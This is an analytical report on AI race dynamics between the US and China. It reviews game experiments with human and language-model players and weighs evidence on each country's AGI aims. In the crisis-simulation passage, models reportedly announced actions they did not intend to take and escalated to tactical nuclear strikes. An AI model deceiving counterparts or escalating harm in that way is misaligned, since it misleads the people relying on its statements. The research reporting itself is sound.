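*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which people recruited online played companies in a two-player AI race. The main analysis covers 338 of them. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more immediately. We can treat these as restraining and racing. The game lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the players didn't know when it would end. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, or half of it in a tie. But a winner who had raced could lose everything, with a probability equal to the share of rounds in which they had raced multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

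For a nine-round game between players who either always race or always restrain, the average payoffs are roughly:

| Maximum risk | Race alone (T) | Both restrain (R) | Both race (P) | Restrain alone (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 109 | 59 | 61 | 5 |
| 60 percent | 49 | 59 | 27 | 5 |
| 90 percent | 12 | 59 | 7 | 5 |

At 10 percent, racing is the dominant strategy, and mutual racing is slightly better than mutual restraint. At 60 and 90 percent, the game is a stag hunt, and at 90 percent players need very little trust to choose restraint.

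The players paid much less attention to the danger than one would expect from these numbers. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would race less at 90 percent than at 60, but found no significant difference. People's appetite for risk, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices either. The rival's previous move was a better predictor. If the rival had raced in the previous round, a player's odds of racing were about 80 percent higher, which would turn a 50 percent chance into about 65. Players who were behind also tended to race more than players who were ahead. These last two results come from exploratory analysis done after the planned tests had failed, so they need repeating.

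The table may also make restraint look safer than it was, because players didn't have to race all the time. Against a rival that always restrained, a player could race once, take a half-step lead and win the whole prize. In a nine-round game, racing once adds only a ninth of the maximum risk. Even if that maximum is 90 percent, racing once is worth about 99 on average, compared with 59 for mutual restraint. To prevent this, a player had to watch the rival and respond, which is roughly what people did. The experiment models AI competition well if a tiny lead would win everything, but otherwise it probably exaggerates the fear of falling behind.

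The experiment also varied the danger but not the players' beliefs about what the rival wanted. A player who raced after the rival had done so may have decided that the rival was hostile, or may have been punishing it or just trying to keep up, and the moves look the same in each case.

### Language models and beliefs about beliefs

Researchers have started to use language models as players in games, including hypergames, because the models can play far more games than people can and can write predictions about an opponent before each move.

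Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, who also surveyed hypergame theory, compared language models with people in *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (2025). The models played a guessing game in which two players each pick a number, and the one closer to a set fraction of the average wins. If the fraction is two thirds and the players pick 30 and 60, the average is 45 and the target is 30. The smaller number always wins, so zero is the best choice. The people were 132 first-year students and 130 professionals who knew game theory. The researchers ran 25 rounds with each model, then asked Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o to play as first-year students or as expert professors.

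Guessing games are a standard test of how many steps ahead people reason about each other, but the two-player version is a weak test. Choosing zero wins or ties whatever the opponent picks, so a model can play perfectly without predicting what the opponent will do. *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* (2026) criticizes this and similar research more broadly for examining whether models reason strategically without isolating the mechanism behind their choices. A model trained on many descriptions of such games could give the right answer from memory.

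In *Hypergame Rationalisability*, Trencsenyi (2025) uses a logic program called the umpire, which takes an outcome and searches for beliefs under which each player acted sensibly. The study doesn't use language models as players. In one example, the outcome is mutual restraint in a prisoner's dilemma. Players may be selfish, hostile, altruistic or concerned for both sides, and each may attribute any of these attitudes to the other. The umpire finds four perceived games in which mutual restraint is an equilibrium. Each player could perceive any of the four, so there are 16 possible explanations for the outcome. In one, both players have stag-hunt preferences and know it. In others, a player is wrong about why its partner is cooperating.

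For the fall of France, given the payoffs and the French view of their options, the umpire can explain Germany's choice only if Germany expected the French to send their forces north. An analyst can therefore learn either a lot or very little from an outcome about what the players believed. If two governments both held back on AI, that would not show that they trusted each other.

### Language models in races and crises

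Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, put language models into the AI race that Fernández Domingos and Han had designed for people. Each model played against a copy of itself. The table gives the average share of the first five rounds in which each kind of player raced:

| Player | Share of rounds spent racing |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22 percent |
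| Claude Opus 5 | 33 percent |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54 percent |
| People | 56 percent |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73 percent |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83 percent |

A seventh model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, was also near the top of this range. The models played very differently from one another in ways the averages don't show. GPT-5-nano raced 12 to 15 percent of the time whatever the risk. Claude Opus 5 raced almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent, which is roughly what a player would do after comparing the payoffs for always racing and always restraining. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but it hardly reacted to its opponent's previous move, which was the best predictor of what people did.

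Newer models weren't consistently more or less aggressive than older ones. GPT-5.4-nano raced about three times as often as the older GPT-5-nano, and two GPT-5.6 models mostly played like the people who opened aggressively. The two Claude models, also recent, were more cautious than people. The models differ in size and training as well as age, and stronger ones have come out since, so it would be a mistake to extrapolate from these results.

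Changing a few words of instruction affected racing more than the model's age did. When Pham and colleagues changed the description of the company's executive from very cautious to very fond of risk, racing rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. They also wrote prompts in which the executive believes either that rival firms do better through mutual restraint or that one firm can gain only at another's expense. Of the prompts in these studies, these come closest to giving a model a belief about which game it is in, but the paper reports effects only for the risk prompts. Even a large effect would be hard to interpret, because models that follow a description of risk so closely would probably follow one of rivals too, and governments don't form their beliefs by reading a prompt.

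Pham and colleagues also checked whether a model could follow the game, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is older and much smaller than most of today's leading models. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. In a related test, they replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Changing the story around the game changed how the model played when P meant safe, but not when Q did. Liberman and colleagues found that people also respond to the name of a game, but they had an understandable reason, since they could use the name to judge what to expect from each other.

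Simulated military crises give models more opportunity to form beliefs about an opponent. In *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026), Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. One state had better technology and the other a stronger military, according to Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*. Each turn, both sides announced their intentions before acting, so each had to decide whether to believe the other. The models reasoned about what the opponent believed and sometimes announced actions they did not intend to take. They used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games.

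League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, got a different result in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*. In a border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, the models set their own aims and avoided war. They avoided it again when the analysts gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. Then the analysts told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear strikes followed.

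In this report's terms, that instruction gave Red a reason other than fear of Blue to race. If Payne's models escalated because of the aims they had, the 95 percent figure is weak evidence of mistrust. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, though. Their players could also write their own moves, while Payne's chose from a menu, and League and Dawson say they can't tell which difference mattered.

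*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) changed the structure of a repeated security dilemma more systematically. In the basic version, the models' written reasoning included arguments for striking first as a precaution and arguments for trying to keep cooperation going. Adding more powers to the game raised the probability of war by 16.3 percentage points. The result held when the researchers left out any one model, so it didn't depend on any single one. It also matters for AI competition, because companies and other governments could join a race that most formal models treat as a contest between two countries. League and Dawson warn that a model's account of its own reasoning can be false, so the arguments for striking first, which sound like fear, may not explain the models' choices.

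### From players to governments

Most of these experiments involved small sums of money or none. Larger sums don't necessarily make people less cooperative. On the American television show *Friend or Foe*, pairs of contestants decided whether to share winnings of between $200 and $16,400. If both chose "friend", they split the money. If only one chose "foe", that player took it all, and if both did, neither got anything. A little over half of the contestants chose "friend", and in one set of 315 games that proportion was about the same whether or not more than $3,000 was at stake.

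However, contestants whose partner chose "foe" got nothing whatever they chose, so P and S were equal. The only reason to choose "foe" was to take the partner's share. A government that restrains itself while its rival races may end up much worse off than if both had raced, and contestants had no such outcome to fear. The show's evidence on high stakes is therefore about greed, and we can learn little from it about rivals who race because they are afraid.

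Another problem is that students don't know how officials think, and using experts as players helps with this. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts with language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and the models agreed on a good deal but differed significantly in what they chose to do. The models tested are now old. Newer ones may imitate experts better, but even a perfect imitation of American experts would not reveal what Chinese leaders want.

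A model that plays a foreign government has the same limitation. In November 2025, NATO defence attachés faced a Russia played by AI in an imagined Arctic crisis. According to the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), the system used a weighted model of Russian priorities, institutions and limits on escalation. Attachés can use such a game to practise against one idea of Russia and find out where their plans fail. They can't use it to learn whether Russia would prefer mutual restraint, because the people who chose the weights had already decided how much the simulated Russia values each outcome.

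*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of RAND exercises about how the American government should respond to the development of AGI. Participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual processes. This fits the idea that a country's beliefs about its own payoffs can decide which game it is in. But the participants arrived with these beliefs, and people who favour aggressive policies may be more inclined to expect a first-mover advantage. RAND could test whether the beliefs affect the advice by telling half the groups that a lead in AGI would last and the other half that rivals would soon catch up, then comparing how they recommend responding to a rival that has verifiably stopped.

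## American beliefs about China's AI aims and the evidence on those aims

The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) writes in *How China Thinks About AI* that he often hears people argue that America should slow down AI development before somebody builds a machine that escapes human control. According to this argument, however, America can't slow down unless China does, and China won't. The argument depends on what China would do, yet Thompson reports that many people who make it begin by admitting that they aren't experts on China.

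Americans who say China won't slow down could mean that its government wants to lead the world in AI, that it is racing to build AGI, or that it would keep racing even if America held back. Evidence for one of these claims isn't necessarily evidence for the others. Only the last claim, if true, would put China in a prisoner's dilemma.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. This was the first of ten key recommendations in USCC's *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 commissioners approved. The programme would give AI, cloud and data-centre companies multiyear contracts and a defence rating that gives them priority for supplies.

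One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the military. He told Martina and Tong (2024) of Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", but the commission's report offers no evidence for the claim. In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely found only a handful of references to AGI in the report's 793 pages, all in passages recommending that America race to build it.

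The commission did have evidence that China wanted to lead in AI. USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the report, cites a 2017 government plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and the AI+ initiative to spread the technology through the economy. It estimates that the Chinese state had led more than $150 billion of investment in chips since 2014, not counting a further $47.5 billion fund. But the chapter also reports that Chinese firms were about five years behind the leaders in mass-producing the most advanced processors, and that Alibaba's chairman thought Chinese AI developers were at least two years behind American ones. Before releasing a chatbot, a company also had to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to test whether its answers were politically safe.

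The chapter also traces China's technological nationalism partly to a fear of domination by more advanced foreign powers, and says that Chinese leaders wanted self-sufficiency because they thought the world was becoming more hostile. A supporter of Jervis's spiral model could cite these passages as easily as a supporter of the deterrence model could cite the plans for world leadership.

The commission adds to the confusion by defining AGI in two ways. It describes systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, but also says they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The first description is what most people mean by AGI, and the second is close to superintelligence. A Chinese company could want AGI in the usual sense even if its government doesn't want something close to superintelligence.

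The recommendation also leaves out the outcome in which neither country builds AGI. The 1903 memorandum on the Seistan railway had the same gap, and in both cases readers can't tell which game the writers thought they were in.

Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the programme, defended it in an interview with Axios (2025). He had told his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to discover it. That May, The Washington Times (2025) reported that he advised assuming "at all times" that China's "best is behind the curtain". He put the cost of the programme at $10 billion to $30 billion and dismissed worries that it would start an arms race, because he thought one was already under way.

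This is a reasonable warning about what China can do. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just surprised many Americans with a strong model, and the Soviet biological weapons programme shows how much a government can hide. But if people use the rule to judge what China wants, no evidence about its models can correct them. They will conclude from weak models that China is hiding better ones, and from strong models that it is racing.

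### How the belief spread

The claim that China is racing to AGI predates the commission's report. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article based on a forthcoming academic paper, traces the claim from 2017 to 2026. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

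Other companies used China to argue against regulation. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would make American firms fall behind Chinese ones. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* recounts that in 2021 a national commission on AI, chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that America would probably lose its lead to China within a decade if it didn't act. The AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, has a timeline showing the race with China growing from an occasional talking point into part of how institutions work.

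Under President Biden, the main policy was to keep advanced chips out of China. Transformer reports that officials increasingly believed that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. President Trump's advisers also saw a race but defined winning differently. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that winning meant having the world run on American technology, and argued for letting Chinese AI systems run on American chips. His colleague Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction. Officials thus cited the race both to restrict chip sales under Biden and to argue for more sales under Trump.

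Companies also cited China when asking for different policies. OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times, in support of requests ranging from faster data centre construction to looser copyright rules. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), both parties in Congress came to accept that regulation must not cause America to lose the race, though Democrats also argued that well-designed rules could help innovation.

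Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, wants tighter export controls. It argues that America and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that this would also help efforts to work with Chinese experts on safety. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* replies that people in the field have been saying AGI is two years away since 2017, and that Anthropic assumes powerful AI would spread almost immediately. The disputed assumptions concern how soon a lead would matter and how much benefit it would bring, rather than Chinese intentions.

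The same is true of the best-known remarks by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in the AI talks with China. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, paraphrased Bessent to Thompson as saying that it's "all over" if America loses AI to China, because a superintelligent China could destroy American cyber and nuclear capabilities. Bessent himself wrote on social media that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard, an objection that doesn't depend on what China wants.

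*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares the technology industry's lobbying to past cases in which groups with privileged information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. The comparison is a good reason to check the industry's claims, but those claims could be true even if companies profit from them. Transformer accepts that some of the people who spread the story believe it. Transformer's own main funder also financed several of the organisations that Transformer says shaped Biden's policy.

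Altman in 2017 and Helberg in 2024 made nearly the same claim, and Helberg's came with no more public evidence than Altman's. This suggests that the claim probably became widely accepted more through repetition than through new information.

Lovely compares it to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials and politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. The warning helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency. The Soviet Union turned out to have four such missiles, while the United States had dozens. Satellites could settle that argument because missiles can be counted, but there is no equivalent way to establish a government's aims.

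### What Beijing's plans say about AGI

The strongest case that Beijing does want AGI is *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, published in October 2025 by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation. It begins with the 2017 plan, which included research into "general artificial intelligence" models and theory. In 2018 President Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership group, that AI was a key to winning the initiative in global technological competition, and he urged scientists to venture into AI's uncharted zones. Xi didn't use the term AGI, but Jamestown argues that his instructions presupposed it.

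Lovely reads the same 2017 plan as ordinary industrial policy. The plan aimed for an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, only a little more than forecasters in 2024 predicted for China. A government expecting machines that could do most human work would presumably have set a much higher target.

In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, the Politburo called for the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, usually translated as artificial general intelligence. In early 2025, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, published an imagined debate between a believer and a sceptic that discussed this statement. The believer takes it as a sign of serious ambition. The sceptic answers that the phrase can also mean "general-purpose AI", and that a later article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, explained it as AI that can do many tasks instead of one. The industry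 ministry then listed "AGI" among its funding priorities, alongside the metaverse. It described projects to build data centres with 1,024 chips each, at a time when American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

Local governments were more explicit about AGI. Beijing's city government backed an institute for general AI in 2020 and in 2023 promised to explore "new paths toward AGI". Anhui province had a three-year plan for AGI, and Shanghai announced a programme in April 2025. That month Xi told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. Jamestown reads this as a tacit endorsement of AGI, but that is again an inference, because Xi was speaking about AI in general.

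Analysts disagree most sharply about the AI+ plan of August 2025, in which China's cabinet explained how AI should spread through the economy. Transformer reports that the plan doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. Jamestown says it calls for capable general models and AI agents in every sector, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035, and concludes that it "effectively" made applied AGI a national goal. Both descriptions of the text can be right, so the dispute is over whether a government that wants powerful general models everywhere is pursuing AGI even if it never says so.

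Jamestown argues persuasively that a government can spread today's AI and still pursue breakthroughs, so China's emphasis on adoption doesn't prove that it is indifferent to AGI. Jamestown's case for a national AGI target is weaker, because the national documents it quotes mostly don't mention AGI by name. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 did mention general AI, but it promised only to "explore development paths" towards it, which shows official interest in AGI but doesn't set a target.

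### Companies, money and chips

Several Chinese companies have been much clearer about their AI aims than their government has. By early 2025, according to ChinaTalk, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said "Our destination is AGI", and the heads of Zhipu, Moonshot and Alibaba had expressed similar ambitions. In September 2025, according to Jamestown, Alibaba's chief executive called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Others were less convinced, including Baidu's Robin Li, who said that the best AI was still far from AGI and that nobody knew how to get there.

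Helberg's statement was therefore partly true if he meant some Chinese companies' ambitions, but he said "China". ChinaTalk ends its debate by noting that the question "Is China racing to AGI?" treats founders, investors and officials as one actor.

American companies also race against each other. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) argues in one passage that the existing race to AGI is mainly between US-based companies, and The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* makes the same point. If they are right, a verified Chinese pause might not be enough to slow the American companies, because each would still fear the others.

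The companies' ambitions were also much larger than their budgets. ChinaTalk compared two Chinese investment plans announced in early 2025 with what American companies had spent the year before:

| Investor | Billions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Amazon (2024) | 77.8 |
| Microsoft (2024) | 75.6 |
| Google (2024) | 52.6 |
| Bank of China's AI programme (five-year plan) | 28 |
| Alibaba (three-year plan) | 17.5 |

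The gap is large, though the comparison is rough. The Bank of China's money was also meant for fields such as robotics and new materials, and not all of the American spending was on AI.

Chinese companies may have spent less because they didn't believe in AGI or because American export controls kept them from buying the chips. In ChinaTalk's debate between a believer and a sceptic, the believer says the companies would build giant clusters if they had the hardware. The sceptic replies that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough in principle for ten clusters of 100,000, but spread them across small data centres that were often partly idle. ChinaTalk judged the sceptic's case stronger overall, especially about the government.

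The chips are better evidence than the plans because a government secretly pursuing AGI could easily leave it out of a public plan, but couldn't build it with large models while leaving most of its computing power unused. Some invented numbers show the difference. If we start with even odds that Beijing is secretly making a state-led push for AGI, and assume that a government making such a push would leave AGI out of its public plan 60 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for one that wasn't, the omission lowers the chance of a secret push from 50 to 39 percent. If a government making the push would leave its chips scattered only 10 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for one that wasn't, scattered chips then lower the chance from 39 to 7 percent.

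A weakness of this reasoning is that it assumes China would race the way America would. In an essay that Thompson quotes, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab writes that Chinese researchers tend to expect AGI to emerge slowly, through robots and contact with the physical world. Americans are more likely to expect a sudden leap driven by software. Each view suits its country's strengths, since America has more chips and China has a stronger robotics industry.

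In 2025, William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology described how Wuhan was building AI into its industry and city life. They argued that learning from real-world data this way could offer a state-backed route to AGI that doesn't depend on ever-larger language models. If so, Americans who judge China's AGI efforts by counting chips could miss a serious one. In hypergame terms, America would have the wrong list of possible Chinese actions, as France had the wrong list of German ones in 1940. But a slow route through factories and robots would give America much more time to notice and respond than France had when Germany attacked through the Ardennes.

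A shortage of chips also makes it hard to tell what China would do if it had more of them, because not being able to race looks the same from outside as deciding not to. China also has strengths that could narrow the gap. According to the Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, China adds more electricity capacity each year than the rest of the world combined, and researchers there publish more than 40 percent of the world's AI papers.

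China may also think it doesn't need to come first. A comment by the writer Gwern, reprinted with Lovely's article, summarises the physicist Steve Hsu's impressions from meetings with Chinese investors, officials and researchers in 2024. Hsu found no interest in an AI arms race, partly because people were confident China could copy any important breakthrough within a few years and profit more from it. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics similarly told Thompson that Chinese companies see themselves as fast followers that can build on American work on alignment and security.

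If Chinese leaders share this confidence, being first should matter less to them. In the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues, a loser who can quickly copy the winner has less reason to race, and the prisoner's dilemma can become a stag hunt. An American slowdown might also slow China for a while, because there would be less to copy. This is an untested inference from what companies say about their strategy. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive interviewed in CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, rejects the claim that China would keep going if America slowed down.

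### The evidence from 2026

A leaked transcript records what Liang Wenfeng told investors at a closed meeting in May 2026. Thompson writes that the remarks revealed Liang's devotion to building AGI, and gives the leak as one reason experts are becoming less certain that China isn't pursuing AGI. Private remarks are usually better evidence than public ones, though a founder talking to investors has reasons to sound ambitious. Liang had also said much the same in public more than a year earlier. The leak makes it harder to dismiss his earlier statements as marketing, but it doesn't show that his aims had changed, and it reveals little about the government's aims.

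Chinese companies were also talking more about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Chorzempa told Thompson that they had begun to mention it in calls with investors, though he described himself as an outlier in thinking that they take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most people believe. By November, jacquesthibs (2026) was reporting in *Trump on superintelligence* that Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist had called self-improvement "a very plain idea".

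The same post gives its author's impression that Chinese AI companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. Alibaba's chief executive is an obvious exception. A company that expects AI to match people but not far exceed them will probably expect less from winning, which makes racing less attractive, but it will probably also worry less about losing control, which makes racing more attractive. So even if the impression is right, we can't infer from it alone which game these companies think they are in.

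The evidence about the government changed less. In September Sheehan told Thompson that AI was by far the technology Chinese leaders cared about most, but that they saw it as a way to improve a huge number of industries. He said Americans fit each new development into a story about how close AGI is, while Chinese leaders judge it without that story in mind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October, found that China did not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat America to superintelligence. In November *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival, but it didn't call for slowing down.

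The claim that China is racing to AGI described its leading companies more accurately in late 2026 than in 2024. The public evidence on the Chinese government shows growing interest in AGI but no crash programme. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* points out that Beijing's internal debates are closed, so scholars have to infer its intentions from public statements and successive drafts of rules. A secret programme is therefore possible, but that is not evidence that one exists.

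### Is America in a prisoner's dilemma with China?

When Thompson asked whether America's leading AI companies were in a prisoner's dilemma with China, Sheehan said that the dynamic was real. But he doubted that superintelligence would give China the "decisive strategic advantage" that American security officials talk about. He said that specialists in nuclear security find the idea hard to accept.

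These two answers are in tension, because if winning brings no decisive advantage, racing alone is worth less and the game is less likely to be a prisoner's dilemma. Sheehan may have meant only that each side is afraid to stop first, which can also be true in a stag hunt. Many people who use the phrase "prisoner's dilemma" probably mean the same. If so, they haven't claimed that China would race even if it knew America was holding back.

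American views fit more than one of the three kinds of disagreement described at the start. Some Americans are in case (b), because they would like both countries to slow down but are convinced that China wants to race and never would. In 2024 they had little public evidence for that belief, and better information about China could change what they recommend.

The most powerful people on the record sound different. Asked about a possible loss of control over AGI, Kuiken told Axios that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government. In September 2026, just after a summit with Xi, Trump ruled out putting brakes on AI and said that he would rather not combine efforts with China "because we're leading by a lot", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). If that is his reason, he isn't acting mainly out of fear that China will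 race.

These statements fit case (a), in which a country correctly prefers to race, or case (c), in which it is wrong about what winning would bring. Nobody can yet tell which case applies, because nobody has won. Leaders also exaggerate when they bargain, and by November Trump was talking about joint guardrails with Xi. The safest inference is that correcting American beliefs about China would change some people's minds but might not have changed policy in 2024 or most of 2026.

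The mistake about China also differed from the standard perceptual dilemma, in which the rival ranks mutual restraint first and the other side fails to see it. The evidence from 2024 suggests that Chinese leaders weren't ranking restraint against racing at all, because they saw AI as a way to modernise the economy. Many in Washington saw a race to build a machine that would determine who ruled the world. Chinese leaders could start racing as soon as they came to share that view, so the lack of a Chinese race in 2024 is weak evidence about what China would do later.

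### How a wrong belief can become truer

A belief that China is racing can come true without China's preferences changing. Suppose China has the stag-hunt payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and at first sees a 60 percent chance that America will hold back. That is above the threshold of one half, so China holds back too. American officials then call for a new Manhattan Project, restrict chip sales and announce that they mean to win. China lowers its estimate to 30 percent and races. Americans are now right that China is racing, but would still be wrong to say that it prefers to race when America holds back.

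There is some evidence that American policy has had effects of this kind. The USCC itself reported that export controls, together with China's own ambitions, had made the Chinese chip industry develop faster. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the New America think tank, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when Washington published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Transformer, which reported this, argues that the race narrative could be self-fulfilling, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also warns that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold.

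Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, quotes a researcher at the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek who expressed similar feelings. The researcher, Liu Shengyu, expected AI to overtake him at his own speciality within a year but felt he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". Liu also wrote that he especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. But he is one employee, and he described a race between companies, so he might have felt the same if American officials had never mentioned China.

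Better technology could explain much of the change too. As models improved, AGI became easier to believe in everywhere, and Chinese companies saw from DeepSeek's success that they could compete. The two explanations can't be separated by timing, because Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the same day that DeepSeek released R1. Some Chinese ambition also predates the recent American measures. American policy probably contributed, but the public record doesn't show how much.

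ChinaTalk suggested in 2025 that it would count as a real change if the Chinese government or major investors radically concentrated their resources while changing their public tone. In 2026, Transformer still found no concerted government move to centralise computing power. Such a move would not show whether China had always meant to race or had been frightened into it, because China would concentrate its resources in the same way in either case. Many Americans will nonetheless take it as proof that they were right about China all along.

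## Chinese beliefs about American aims and what the 2026 talks changed

How China reacts to American AI policy depends on what people in China think the policy is for. Chinese leaders would have little reason to speed up AI development if they saw a ban on chip sales as a narrow military precaution, but a strong reason if they saw it as an attempt to keep China behind forever.

Most evidence about these beliefs comes from published writing that Chinese officials have approved or at least tolerated. This writing is better evidence of what people can say in China than of what the leadership privately thinks.

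### Containment and lasting dominance

In March 2023 Xi Jinping said that Western countries led by the United States were carrying out all-round containment, encirclement and suppression of China. Chinese leaders rarely name the United States so directly.

*Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contains a milder version of the same complaint about AI. The report comes from a centre at Tsinghua University that has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI with the Brookings Institution since 2019. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, writes that much of the American policy debate is now about "winning the AI race". She asks Americans to stop viewing every part of AI governance in terms of containment.

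Lu Chuanying of Tongji University says the United States wants lasting leadership in AI. In Lu's account, the Trump administration's AI policies of July 2025 were meant to keep American technology a generation ahead, through data centres and export controls, and to turn that lead into global standards. Zhou Li's *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* ("From technological change to global governance", 2026) similarly describes Stargate, a $500 billion American computing project, as an attempt to consolidate an advantage.

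These writers read American policy correctly on this point. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead of rivals in key technologies was no longer enough, and that America must keep as large a lead as possible. But a country that wants to win a race may still prefer that there be no race. Chinese readers who infer from Sullivan's speech that America would race even if China held back assume too much, as do Americans who draw the same conclusion about China from its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

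Some of the Chinese writers leave room for American policy to change. Xiao's request for a new mindset implies that she doesn't think American aims are fixed. Zhou thinks the American government is contradicting itself, because the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk while the American military was reportedly using generative AI to choose targets in Iran.

Qi Haotian, writing about military AI in the Tsinghua report, is more pessimistic about both countries. He describes a spiral in which each side speeds up for fear of falling behind, and both could "win the race but lose security". But he says this is worse than a security dilemma, because both sides want to preserve what they have and also hope to use the technology to change things in their own favour. In Glaser's terms, Qi thinks both countries are greedy as well as insecure. Chinese scholars have little to gain from saying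 this about China, which makes it more credible than the usual assurance that China doesn't seek an arms race. If he is right, the military side of the rivalry isn't a pure perceptual dilemma, and reassurance alone won't end it.

### When a warning looks like a trick

In spring 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of users access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society describes the Chinese reaction in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of specialists' comments on the May summit. At first, Chinese officials treated the model's abilities as American hype, or as a pretext for denying China access. Later they worried that American companies would build powerful cyber tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese networks exposed.

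In September, after a week of alarm in Silicon Valley about AI destroying humanity, China dismissed what it saw as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI's dangers on 13 September. His main concern was that deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" could damage social stability. Cyberthreats came second, and he didn't mention human extinction.

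If Chinese leaders doubt American warnings, that can change which game they think they are in. In the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues, a player that sees little shared danger from a race has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. A Chinese official who thinks American fears are fake will therefore expect America to race even if China holds back. He could expect this even if he privately worries about AI, because it depends only on what he thinks Americans believe.

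The suspicion has some basis. Anthropic warns about AI and also lobbies for tighter controls on chip sales to China, so its warnings support a policy that hurts Chinese companies. The American government publicly refused guardrails for much of September. An observer in Beijing could reasonably conclude that the Americans with the power to slow down weren't frightened enough of AI to do so.

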